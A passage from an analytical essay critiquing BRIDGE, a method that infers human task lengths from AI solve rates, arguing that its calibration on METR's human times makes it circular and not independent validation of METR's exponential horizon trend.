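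p = σ(k(θ − d))

Here θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and k determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The researchers estimate all three from a table of which systems solved which tasks. To convert difficulty into human time, they fit a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of METR's human times.

The method works well with incomplete tables. Liu and colleagues had results for only 51% of the possible pairs of systems and tasks. When they removed half of those results, the new difficulty estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones.

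Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's human times, but METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so individual predictions could still be far off. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 natural-log units, and 80% of predictions would be within a factor of 6.5. Researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. Part of the scatter comes from errors in METR's own times, so BRIDGE's predictions may be closer to the true lengths than this comparison suggests. On the Cybench hacking challenges, its predictions explained only 45% of the variation in first-solve times.

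Liu and colleagues calibrated BRIDGE on METR's human times, so any error in those times carries over to BRIDGE. If METR's times stretch the scale by b = 1.2, BRIDGE's do too, and both methods will show the same false doubling time. BRIDGE also finds exponential growth, with a doubling time of about six months, but this is not independent validation of METR's trend, though Liu and colleagues describe it that way.

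The argument for a straight line is also partly circular. Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time because ability on their scale should rise steadily over time and METR found that horizons grow exponentially. They then use this line to show that horizons grow exponentially. The good fit on METR's tasks is separate evidence for the line, but only over the range of those tasks. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a problem even within that range. If tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a method that uses only AI results will predict nearly the same human time for both.

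Using BRIDGE as the only source of human times creates a more basic circularity. Suppose a migration takes people 100 hours but is as easy for AI systems as METR's two-hour tasks. BRIDGE will estimate its length as two hours. A horizon based on that estimate can't show that AI systems can now do 100 hours of human work, because the method has removed the difference between people and AI that the horizon is supposed to measure.

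BRIDGE's horizons also differ from METR's. BRIDGE estimates a horizon of about two hours for the best system it tested, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, while METR estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model. Both estimates could be right, since METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

For archival tasks, BRIDGE is more useful as a check than as a correction. If a project has 200 recorded hours but AI systems solve it as often as they solve METR's three-hour tasks, an evaluator should look for unrelated work in the log, tests that are too easy, or a solution in the training data. If none of these explains the difference, the evaluator should keep the 200-hour figure. Lowering it to match the AI results would hide a real AI strength, and dropping the task would bias the suite towards tasks that are hard for AI.
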